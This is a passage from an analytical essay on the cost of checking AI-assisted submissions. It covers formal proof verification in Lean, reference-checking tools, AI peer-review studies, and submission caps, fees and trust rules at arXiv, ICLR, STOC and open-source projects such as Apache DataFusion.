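Sanctions apply after somebody has found an error, but some states are also trying to settle beforehand who must look for errors. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that the State Bar of California has proposed explicitly requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and that Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch for its citations. These proposals mostly restate what Rule 11 already requires of lawyers, but they may reach people who did not know about that requirement.

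The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that help judges research and interpret the law, but not a law firm's own research tool. The supplier must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, and the organization using it must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The cost therefore falls on the user organization, which has to employ the checker, and partly on the supplier. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for most systems of this kind and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

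The Act also requires suppliers to help overseers stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. Flawed advice misled the doctors in the Pakistani trial even though they had training in evaluating AI output. The Act entitles overseers to the "necessary support" but sets no minimum time for each decision, so an organization could still give a competent overseer too many decisions to check.

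## Whether machines can do the checking

Competent overseers are of little use if they have no time, so it matters how much of the checking computers can take over, which depends on the kind of check. A proof checker confirms that every step of a mathematical proof follows from the rules of logic. A reference checker looks for cited papers in databases. An AI reviewer reads a paper or code and gives an opinion. Proof checkers are by far the most reliable, but they work only on proofs written in a formal language, and gatekeepers receive very little in that form.

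### Checking every step of a proof

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Reading it at one line per second, forty hours a week, would take more than two years.

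Nobody had to check the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by hand, because Lean's core program compares each step with a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. On the day of the release, Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without errors and that a second, independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct.

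A bug in a checker could let a false proof through, and Lean had such a bug earlier in the year. The communities therefore used several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem. The checkers also worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere with them.

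AI has also greatly reduced the work of producing proofs that a computer can check. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), people needed about 20 work-years to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, which came to about 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Line counts somewhat overstate the AI's output, since machine-written proofs are often longer than they need to be. Another AI-written proof shrank from about 500,000 lines to 200,000 after pruning.

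People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how easily this goes wrong. In Fermat's Last Theorem, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number of at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version stated for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove than intended would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

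In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 of these cases the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper, for example, claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered everything, but a reader who sees it beside a paper could easily assume it does.

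A theorem's statement can take a long time to read. The company Axiom used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. At 100 lines an hour, an expert would need 56 hours to read them. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. The best evidence that those definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, presumably because a wrong definition would have made the theorem false.

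The Riemann hypothesis was much easier in this respect because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it. More than 700 people have contributed to Mathlib, so anyone who proves a theorem about its definitions benefits from checking that others have already done. That may be why *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, by seven Lean specialists (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), calls for a coordinated effort and warns that formalizing everything as fast as possible would probably do lasting damage.

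Mathematicians also have yet to explain the new ideas in the Riemann proof, and a proof checker can't do that for them.

### Looking up references

Whether a cited paper exists also has a definite answer, but software is surprisingly bad at determining it. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found problems with 33, including wrong titles, authors and identifiers, and papers they could not find.

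| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than bad ones, so its warnings did not help identify bad references on this test. It is designed for papers in the layout of one group of conferences, which may be part of the reason. RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the sound references. For a paper with forty genuine references, it would raise about twenty false alarms. Checking those at three minutes each would take an hour, compared with two hours to look up all forty by hand.

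False references are much rarer in ordinary papers than in this test. At the rate Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central, RefChecker would cut the time needed to find each one from about 18 hours to just under ten, and nearly all of the remaining time would be spent on false alarms.

The test was small, and one document supplied 26 of the 33 problems, so these rates may not hold elsewhere. Better rates are possible. The program that Xu, Qiu and colleagues ran on 2.2 million references flagged only about one in 870, though nobody knows how many bad references it missed. Many errors arise when a tool misreads a reference in a PDF or searches a database that does not include the paper.

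Authors can dismiss most false alarms at a glance, and conferences can catch some of the false references that remain. ACL, a leading language-processing conference, checked the final versions of its 2026 papers and found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 papers that reviewers had accepted.

### AI reviewers against paid experts

AI reviewers attempt the part of checking that requires expertise. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares them with human experts working under unusually good conditions. The study used 124 papers from rapidPeer, a service developed at Harvard that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before the authors submit them to a journal. The experts wrote 134 reviews between 2019 and 2026, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality.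 King and Worthington had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 review every paper twice, once with the experts' instructions and once with a custom prompt and web access.

The main judge was GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, OpenAI. It compared unlabeled human and AI reviews of each paper, first overall and then in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources. Because the order in which an AI judge reads two texts can affect its choice, GPT-5.5 judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if the model chose it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

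GPT-5.5 preferred the reviews Claude wrote with web access in 132 of 134 pairs, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two pairs, its choice changed with the order of the reviews. The AI reviews also did better in all seven areas. Three former journal editors then read ten pairs each, without knowing that AI had written any of the reviews, and preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 cases.

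A separate audit checked the reviews against the manuscripts. It found 57 errors in 1,039 assessments of the AI's claims (5.5%) and 152 in 956 assessments of the experts' claims (15.9%). The AI reviews cited no invented sources. Because even well-paid experts make these errors, authors have always had to check their reviewers too.

An AI judge might favor reviews just because they are longer or written in an AI's style. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, notes that Claude kept its lead when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length, and when they had the human reviews rewritten in an AI's style. Claude also won at least 132 pairs when the judge could read the full manuscript.

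These controls make the result hard to dismiss, but critics have found weaknesses in the design. *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) lists several. Most of the papers were quantitative, an AI generated the areas for comparison, and the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. The editors had not read the manuscripts either, so they could tell whether a review was clear and thorough but had little way of knowing whether its criticisms were right. The audit partly makes up for this. King and Worthington also have a stake in rapidPeer, which they helped create and run, although their findings are unfavorable to a service that sells human reviews.

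King and Worthington did not study whether papers improved after revision, whether AI reviews lead editors to better decisions, or what would happen to science if every journal switched to AI reviewers. RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal, which editors have to decide.

Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a comparison covering 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, two editors of a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human ones on five of seven criteria. In *CMU Paper Reviewer*, expert scientists judged each criticism individually, and an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, matched or beat the best human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. That is a demanding standard, since an author cannot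 count on getting the best reviewer.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that AI reviews covered more of the concerns human reviewers had raised than a single human review did, but most of this advantage disappeared after adjusting for length. Together, the studies suggest that a strong model now gives authors better comments than a typical volunteer reviewer does, at least on quantitative papers, but they don't establish whether such a model should decide what gets published.

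### One AI review for every paper

AAAI tested AI reviews at full scale for its 2026 conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes how the system produced one review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day. The system examined each paper in five stages, covering story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then criticized and revised its own draft. Each finished review was clearly labeled as AI-generated, gave no score or recommendation, and did not replace any human reviewer.

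The organizers received 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members. On average, respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The largest gap was for spotting technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But respondents also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and put more emphasis on minor issues. Among committee members, 46.6% said the AI had found something a person would probably have missed, and 49.4% said it had missed something a person would probably have caught. The survey was optional, so people with stronger opinions may have been more likely to respond.

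Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt to the same kind of model. It found 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those about significance. The most common complaint in the survey's written comments was likewise poor judgment of a paper's novelty and importance.

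The trial did not reduce anyone's workload. Some respondents complained that the long AI reviews gave them more to read. If three people each spent ten minutes on every AI review, the reading took about 11,500 hours, in addition to the roughly 400,000 hours of human reviewing in the same phase. Only 13.8% of committee members said that the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

A conference would save far more time if AI could reject weak papers before anyone read them. Verma asked six OpenAI models to review 137 papers from a 2017 conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all of the papers, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds. All six models are now old, and Verma did not give them a target acceptance rate. An organizer could also rank papers by a model's scores instead of relying on its verdicts.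 *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites one system, calibrated on past reviews, whose scores agree with a human reviewer's about as well as two human reviewers' scores agree with each other. That level of agreement is modest, because human reviewers often disagree.

### Faster review, more to review

Even a good AI reviewer can leave gatekeepers with more work if it attracts more submissions. Economists call this a rebound effect, in which people use more of something when it becomes cheaper, and this cancels part of the saving. Suppose a maintainer reviews 20 pull requests a month at an hour each, and an AI reviewer cuts this to 50 minutes each. The monthly total falls from 20 hours to 16 hours and 40 minutes. If contributors then send 22 pull requests, the total rises to 18 hours and 20 minutes, and half of the saving is gone. At 24 pull requests the total is back to 20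 hours, and above that the maintainer spends more time reviewing than before.

*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) tests for this effect on GitHub. In February 2025 the site introduced Copilot Reviewer, which comments on pull requests within minutes and leaves the decision to a human. The researchers compared how workload changed from March 2024 to February 2026 for 689 maintainers who began using it and 1,902 who did not.

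After adopting the tool, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, with about 14% more review comments on each, or about 25% more comments in total. A maintainer who used to deal with 20 pull requests a month and five comments on each, or 100 comments, would now have 22 pull requests with 5.7 comments each, or about 125.

The number of pull requests from people jumped in the first month, then dropped back and eventually fell below the level in the comparison group, while the number from bot accounts kept growing. Pull requests from people also became smaller, with 14% fewer added lines. Most of the bots are simple programs that make routine changes according to fixed rules, not AI agents. Maintainers merged pull requests from people slightly faster when Copilot had reviewed them, but merged those from bots more slowly. At any given moment, an open pull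 request with a Copilot review was 4.2% more likely to be merged than one without if it came from a person, and 21.5% less likely if it came from a bot.

The study is fairly good evidence that AI review does not automatically reduce maintainers' work, but it can't show how many hours they gained or lost. A comment may take seconds or half an hour to deal with, and a pull request that waits longer does not necessarily take more work. Maintainers also chose whether to adopt Copilot, and some may have done so because they expected a busy period. The tool would then appear to have caused submissions that were coming anyway.

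More submissions can help a project, as the accurate AI-assisted reports sent to curl show, but faster checking alone may not free up gatekeepers' time.

### When authors and reviewers use the same AI

Two copies of the same AI model make many of the same mistakes, unlike a human reviewer and an author, who usually have different blind spots. Kuhle models how these shared mistakes could affect a whole field, as well as when readers ignore, check or trust an author.

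Suppose a question has a yes-or-no answer, and instead of reading the papers on it, people ask an AI to report the majority view. Careful authors reach the right answer with probability *q*, independently of one another. A share *s* of the papers simply adopts the answer of one AI model, which is right with probability *p*. When that model is wrong, all of its papers are wrong together, so only the careful papers can be right, and they make up (1 − *s*)*q* of the literature. They win the majority if this is more than half, which means that

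*s* < 1 − 1/(2*q*).

If careful authors are right 80% of the time, the limit on the share of papers that copy the AI is 1 − 1/1.6, or 37.5%. Suppose there are 1,000 papers and the AI is wrong. If 300 papers copy it, about 560 of the other 700 are right, so the majority view is correct. If 400 copy it, only about 480 are right, so the majority view is wrong. By Kuhle's Proposition 4, the summary of a large literature is practically always right below the limit, but above it is right only as often as the AI. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the error rate jumps from almost zero to 10% at the limit, and when the summary is wrong, everyone who relies on it makes the same mistake.

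Proposition 5 adds an AI referee. It accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer but only a share *r* of those that disagree, whether or not they are right. The limit then falls to

*s* < 1 − 1/(*q*(1 + *r*)).

With *q* at 80% and a referee that accepts half of the dissenting papers, the limit is 16.7%. Suppose the AI is wrong and 200 of 1,000 papers copy it. About 640 of the 800 careful papers are right, but the referee accepts only 320 of them. It accepts the other 160 careful papers and the 200 copies because they agree with the AI, so the accepted papers favor the wrong answer by 360 to 320. Without the referee, the right answer would have won by 640 to 360. If the referee accepts fewer than a quarter of dissenting papers, the AI's answer wins even when nobody has used AI to write a paper.

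Kuhle's remedy is to have summaries draw on preprint servers, which bypass the AI referee. This restores the 37.5% limit but cannot raise it.

The model probably exaggerates the danger. Scientists weigh evidence rather than count papers, so one decisive experiment can outweigh many weak studies. An AI referee that could recognize good evidence would accept correct dissent more often than mistaken dissent. If authors who use AI adopt its answer only half the time and otherwise work independently, the limit in Proposition 4 doubles to 75%. But human authors also share mistakes, for instance when they learned the same faulty method, which would make a wrong consensus more likely.

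Using a different company's model as the checker may not help much. Kuhle cites a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated, even across companies. GPT-5.5 may therefore have missed some of the same errors as Claude when it judged Claude's reviews, although the human editors could not have shared Claude's oversights in the same way. Presentation can also sway an AI reviewer, so a well-written paper may get a better verdict than its content deserves.

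### Who pays, and who answers for a wrong verdict

Computing is cheap compared with expert labor. Biswas and colleagues put the cost of AAAI's system at less than $1 a paper, or under $23,000 in all. Six hours of a reviewer's time would cost about $415 at the wage Aczel and colleagues use. Elsevier receives 4.2 million papers a year, and AI reviews of them at $1 each would cost well under 1% of the annual profit of its parent company's scientific division. A more thorough review with many web searches would presumably cost more.

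The people who need the check do not always pay for the computing. OpenAI, whose model wrote AAAI's reviews, donated the computing as a sponsor. Other conferences can't count on such gifts, and one that depended on them would be vulnerable if they stopped. Copilot Reviewer, by contrast, requires a subscription. When Anthropic asked the mathematician behind the Xena blog to look at its Fermat proof, the code was too large for the mathematician's computer, so the company lent a machine with 96 processor cores. Volunteers supplied the machines that checked the Riemann proof.

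Responsibility for AI output is harder to hand over than the labor cost of checking it. The *Journal of Finance* lets referees draft their reports with AI if they fact-check the result and remain accountable for it, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*. Elsevier bars its reviewers from uploading any part of a manuscript to an AI tool, so they can use one only to polish their language or search the literature. Many reviewers evidently go further than such rules allow. An AI detector classified about 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. If that is roughly right, many authors received AI-generated reviews that the reviewers may not have checked.

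Turner would let AI reviews help authors improve their papers but leave the decision to publish to an editor who is accountable for it. King and Worthington suggest that journals could publish an official review prompt. Authors would run it themselves and submit the AI's review with their paper, along with a letter explaining where they disagree. This would return much of the checking to authors, who can fix mistakes before anyone else has to read them. The editor would still need some independent check, because authors who know the prompt can revise a paper until it passes.

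A referee who signs an AI's review and is accountable for it also needs time to check it. At the error rate King and Worthington found, a review with twenty claims contains about one that is wrong. To find it, the referee has to check all twenty against the manuscript, which requires much of the reading the AI was supposed to save. The referee may also be tempted to skip the check, since people tend to trust a machine that is usually right.

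## Limits, fees and trust rules for submissions

Gatekeepers can also reduce the work of checking by taking in fewer submissions. They may limit how many each person can send, charge a fee, or favor people they already trust. Careful submitters then bear part of the burden, because they too have to wait, pay or prove themselves.

### Limits on how much one person can send

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Gault (2026) reports that volunteer moderators previously decided case by case whom to slow down. Monthly submissions had nearly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and those papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) called the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's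 editorial advisory council, blamed a fairly small share of authors whose many low-quality papers delay other people's by days or weeks.

Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, compared with a monthly average of about 3% over the previous two years. But October is a day longer, and the daily rate rose by only 1%, so one month can't show whether the cap slowed growth. The total also doesn't show whether moderators now receive fewer bad papers, which was the cap's aim.

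A limit per person doesn't limit the total, because more people can submit. At two papers each, 42,152 submissions require 21,076 submitters. The cap also counts a paper only against the person who submits it, not the co-authors, so someone with 20 papers a month can submit them all with the help of nine other people. telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get around the cap this way.

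Avasthi (2026) argues that paper mills can take turns just as easily, so the cap mainly affects honest researchers, such as a student posting thesis chapters or a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work. A rejected paper also counts toward the limit of two a month, which discourages authors from sending anything a moderator might dislike. Most of these people would probably have to wait a few weeks or ask a co-author for a favor. Avasthi's stronger point is that the cap applies to every field, although submissions in arXiv's AI category had grown more than sixfold in two years.

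In November 2025, SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that the pause was meant to relieve the server's volunteer moderators and encourage authors to distribute their work elsewhere. It reduced the moderators' load, but those at another server may have had to check the papers instead.

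For its 2027 conference, ICLR allows each person to be an author of at most 20 papers, only one of which may lack a qualified reviewer among its authors. The 20-paper limit would have affected fewer than 0.2% of authors in 2026. The organizers find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but they worried that a lower limit would hurt junior researchers, who can't always control which papers their supervisor's name goes on.

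The second limit addresses an imbalance. According to ICLR, about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review. With about 20,000 submissions and three reviews for each, those papers needed about 12,000 reviews, and their authors could supply none. But only about 40% of those papers came from authors with more than one such paper. If those authors had two each, the limit would have removed about 800 papers, or 4% of all submissions. The organizers acknowledge that the limit also gives qualified reviewers a reason to add their names to papers they didn't work on.

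ICLR 2027 received 60,000 submissions, three times as many as the year before, according to *Explaining the New Policies* by STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. STOC adopted stricter rules for 2027. Each author may appear on at most five papers, papers and author names are public, and an author must explain each paper in a 20- to 30-minute video. STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without the new rules. STOC's public list showed 1,665 before the video deadline, but the final number may be lower because papers without a video count as withdrawn.

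The video is evidence that an author understands the proof, since a researcher who does can explain it in an afternoon, while one who got it from an AI has to learn it first. Authors may use AI to help with the slides, but an author has to give the talk on camera. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch the videos, but allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. Watching every video once would take almost 700 hours, or about seven for each of the 99 committee members, far less than reading the proofs. The burden falls on authors, and most heavily on those who understand their work but speak badly on camera or in English. Removing anonymity may also hurt unknown authors, since referees in the experiment by Huber and colleagues were much kinder when they saw a Nobel laureate's name.

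Maintainers on GitHub can limit how many pull requests an outsider has open, accept them only from approved collaborators, or turn them off. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* also describes temporary limits on certain users' activity and a possible rule that every pull request must link to an existing issue. GitHub made the controls optional because they can affect well-meaning first-time contributors the most.

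### Four rules at Apache DataFusion

Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. From June to October, the number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled. Andrew Lamb, one of its maintainers, describes the project's response in a December post. One account had opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Lamb believed most newcomers meant no harm but had used short prompts and barely reviewed the results.

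The project made four changes, according to Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*:

- Contributors without permission to change the code directly may have only three pull requests open at a time, not counting drafts. They have to choose which ones matter most.
- AI agents may open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight, and maintainers close those without it more quickly.
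- A script labels people who send large numbers of pull requests. If they ignore a reviewer's comments or paste in an AI's replies, maintainers close their requests.
- Automated tests now run in the contributor's copy of the project and use the contributor's GitHub allowance. The project's own allowance had become so overloaded that on some days tests took more than seven hours to start.

The last change had the clearest result, cutting the time to run the project's own tests back to minutes. It also moved a burden back to the people who caused it, without anyone having to judge their work. Despite the other three changes, the backlog was still growing on 1 December. With a limit of three per person, 167 people are enough to keep 500 pull requests open. An unread request takes up little of a maintainer's time, so the backlog could grow even while maintainers' work shrank, but good changes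 are probably waiting in it too.

Lamb also asks for changes much more often, even after someone else has approved a pull request. In one case, the author started with more than 1,200 lines of changes, and the project merged 191. In another, Lamb asked the author to read the AI's long comments and rewrite them in the author's own words, which cut the added code from 1,526 lines to 1,164. Lamb spends several rounds of review on this, but later maintainers have less to read.

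### Fees and refundable deposits

A fee discourages weak submissions more than strong ones, because people who send weak submissions expect to gain less from them. In the earlier example of a $500 payment for a valid security report, a careless report has a 2% chance of success, so it is worth $10 on average to its sender. Suppose a careful researcher does $200 worth of work for a 50% chance, and so expects to gain $50. With a $20 fee, the careless sender expects to lose $10, while the careful researcher still expects to gain $30. Any fee between $10 and $50 would deter the careless sender but not the careful researcher.

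A refundable deposit works over a wider range of amounts than a fee. The sender loses it only if the report fails, which happens to 98% of careless reports and half of careful ones. With a $60 deposit, a careless sender expects to lose $58.80 to gain $10, while a careful one expects to lose $30 and still come out $20 ahead. A $60 fee would deter both. In this example, any deposit between about $10 and $100 deters careless senders but not careful ones.

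A project could also return the deposit for any honest report, even a mistaken one. Careful researchers would then risk little, but someone would have to decide which reports were honest. A project that keeps the deposits from rejected reports also has a financial reason to reject them.

Several economic models support fees. Achim cites Lopez-Lira and Seyfi (2026), who find that well-chosen fees can prevent the losses from an AI-driven rise in submissions. In Achim's own model, the fee rises with the scope of the submission, to stop weak researchers from imitating strong ones. In an example with two kinds of researcher, such a fee lets the editor do as well as if quality were visible, provided that research is cheap enough to produce. These results assume ideal fees, but a real editor would have to guess the right amount. The researchers in Achim's model differ in the quality of their work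 but not in what they can afford.

With submission fees, ability to pay can easily matter more than quality. Suppose a well-funded researcher values a publication at $5,000 and has a 5% chance of acceptance, so submitting is worth $250. A researcher in a poorer country, with less money to spend, values it at $300 but has a 50% chance, so submitting is worth $150. A $200 fee would deter only the researcher with the stronger paper. Waivers can correct this if the journal can tell who needs them, but paper mills will claim them too. A deposit helps less than it seems to, because the author still needs the money in advance and risks losing it.

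Many economics and finance journals have charged submission fees for decades, often a few hundred dollars. This shows that researchers will put up with fees in a field where many have a university or grant to pay them. In 2026, IJCAI-ECAI, a large AI conference, charged $100 per paper but waived the fee if none of the paper's authors was on another submission. A newcomer with a single paper could therefore submit for free, unless a co-author had another one.

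Achim cites Cotton (2013), who shows that slow decisions, like fees, discourage authors with little chance of acceptance. Delay doesn't require authors to have money, but it hurts a researcher whose contract ends next year more than a professor with a permanent job, and unlike a fee, it raises no revenue.

Fees make less sense for open-source projects. Someone who reports a bug as a favor gains nothing from it, so even a small charge would probably deter them. Daniel Stenberg considered a refundable charge for curl's security reports in 2025 but thought it would be hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone.

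### Disclosure, bans and penalties

Most projects with rules on AI charge nothing but ask contributors to accept conditions. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examines the published rules of 67 open-source projects and communities as of February 2026. Forty accept AI-assisted work under special conditions, such as disclosing the use of AI or having a person take full responsibility. Fourteen mainly prohibit it, and 13 apply the same standards to all work, with or without AI. The researchers looked for projects that had such rules, so these numbers can't show how common the rules are. They started with 800 of the most popular repositories on GitHub and found explicit AI rules in only 37. They did not study whether the rules work.

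Disclosing AI use takes an honest contributor one sentence and helps the reviewer decide how closely to look. But the contributor may then face more suspicion than someone who used the same tool and didn't disclose it. Yang and colleagues note that little is known about how many people comply, and at curl the honest answers stopped after three or four reports.

A ban on AI-generated submissions saves maintainers from checking the ones people admit to, but they still have to check the ones people don't disclose. Some projects have bans mainly for other reasons. QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, refuses AI-generated code because the code's copyright status is unclear. How often people break a ban can also depend on the hosting site. The programming language Zig moved its development from GitHub to a competitor, Codeberg, and expected fewer people to break its AI ban there because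 GitHub promotes AI tools heavily. The drawing tool tldraw automatically closes all pull requests from outsiders, so it doesn't have to detect AI, but careful outsiders can't contribute code either.

In May 2026, arXiv announced that it would ban authors for a year for submitting AI slop. AI Beat reports that the ban covers invented references and that, after it ends, arXiv will post an author's new papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. This shifts the work of checking those later papers to journals and conferences.

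The penalty works only if someone catches the error. Before the ban, Zhao and colleagues estimated that nearly 79% of false references got past arXiv's moderators. If moderators still catch only about a fifth, the expected penalty is a ban of about two and a half months rather than a year, although readers may report some of the references that moderators miss. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) quotes doubts that arXiv's staff can enforce the policy on so many papers.

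A ban also fails if the offender can return under another name, as happened at curl. arXiv is better protected because, since January, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author. An academic email address used to be enough.

### Vouching and track records

An endorsement moves part of the checking to the person who gives it. In Vouch, a system for software projects by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, a trusted maintainer has to vouch for contributors before they can take part. Projects can also recognize one another's decisions. If ten projects do so, one maintainer's check of a newcomer can save the other nine the same work, but one careless endorsement can also let a bad contributor into all ten.

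In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) gives priority to pull requests that come from people who use the software, come from earlier contributors, have another contributor's approval, or come from GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. Lamb used to favor newcomers, because the project needed programmers and teaching them was an investment. But so many new pull requests arrived that longtime contributors often waited weeks for a review, and larger projects made less progress.

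ezyang, in *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, recommends giving each unknown contributor one chance. After a poor first attempt, the contributor has to offer some costlier signal to get more attention. If a change is basically good and needs only mechanical corrections, ezyang would have the maintainer take it over and let an AI agent finish it, because waiting for the author often wastes the review.

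Contributors with a good record can still submit work that is hard to review. A member of the Node.js project's technical steering committee submitted a 19,000-line pull request written with Claude, and more than 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions. Requiring someone to vouch for the contributor would not have kept the pull request out, because the contributor was already trusted, but a limit on the size of changes might have.

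### The cost to newcomers

Trust rules save time because a larger share of known contributors' work is good. Suppose a project receives 50 pull requests a month from known contributors, 40 of them good, and 100 from newcomers, 20 of them good. Its maintainers have time to review 50. If they choose at random, they find 20 good ones on average. If they review only known contributors, they find 40, but the 20 good changes from newcomers go unread.

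ICLR saw a similar pattern. Of the 2026 papers with no qualified reviewer among their authors, its organizers rejected a quarter before full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with one. Yet many of these papers were excellent. The 2027 rule still lets these authors submit one paper each, which is much fairer than excluding them, though it hurts researchers from other fields and students with several good papers to resubmit. ICLR also moderates new author profiles that lack an institutional email address, which delays people who work outside universities and companies.

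These rules may leave projects short of regular contributors later. Suppose five of a project's regulars leave each year, and one in 40 newcomers who get a review becomes a regular. To replace the five, maintainers have to review 200 newcomers a year, which takes about four hours a week if each review takes an hour. If AI triples the number of newcomers without adding any future regulars, and maintainers can't tell who is serious, they have to do 600 reviews, which takes almost 12 hours a week. Maintainers can reasonably refuse to spend that much time, but the project then slowly loses regulars it doesn't replace.

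Nobody has measured whether trust rules cause such a decline, which would take years to appear. The lower merge rates that Afroz and colleagues found among one-time contributors suggest that newcomers were already having a harder time in 2025. Lamb acknowledges that newcomers need a record to get a review and a review to build a record, but is confident that motivated people will find a way. ezyang admits to "pulling up the ladder" and points out that beginners can now learn an unfamiliar project from a patient AI. Learning the code this way doesn't give a maintainer any reason to trust them.

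Newcomers could earn that trust with work that saves maintainers time. GitHub wants to give more recognition to people who sort issues or improve documentation, since they have shown that they understand a project. Maintainers can also ask for evidence that any newcomer can supply. Kornia, a computer vision library, requires local test output with every functional change, and llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers, asks for a working demonstration with every security report. Preparing this evidence takes submitters some time, as do the quotations that Wiki Education requests from its writers. Projects will lose a few useful but incomplete reports, but a stranger can still get good work accepted without knowing anyone on the project.

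## Paying for verification

Limits and trust rules reduce the number of submissions, but somebody still has to check the rest. Several groups could pay for that work, and each has some reason to think another should.

### Who could pay

| Payer | Why it should pay | Best objection |
|---|---|---|
| Submitters | They gain from acceptance and can avoid many errors cheaply | A charge keeps out people with good work and little money |
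| Publishers and platforms | They earn money from material that others check for free | They can pass the cost on, and small nonprofit journals have no profits to draw on |
| Companies that use the result | They save money by building on software and research that others have checked | A company that doesn't pay gets the same benefit as one that does |
| AI companies | Their products cause much of the extra work | They don't decide what users submit, and much AI-assisted work is good |
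| Foundations | They can support work that earns nothing | Grants end, but the need for checking doesn't |
| Governments | Reliable research and software benefit everyone, including people whom nobody could bill | Taxpayers already fund much of the research and many reviewers' salaries |

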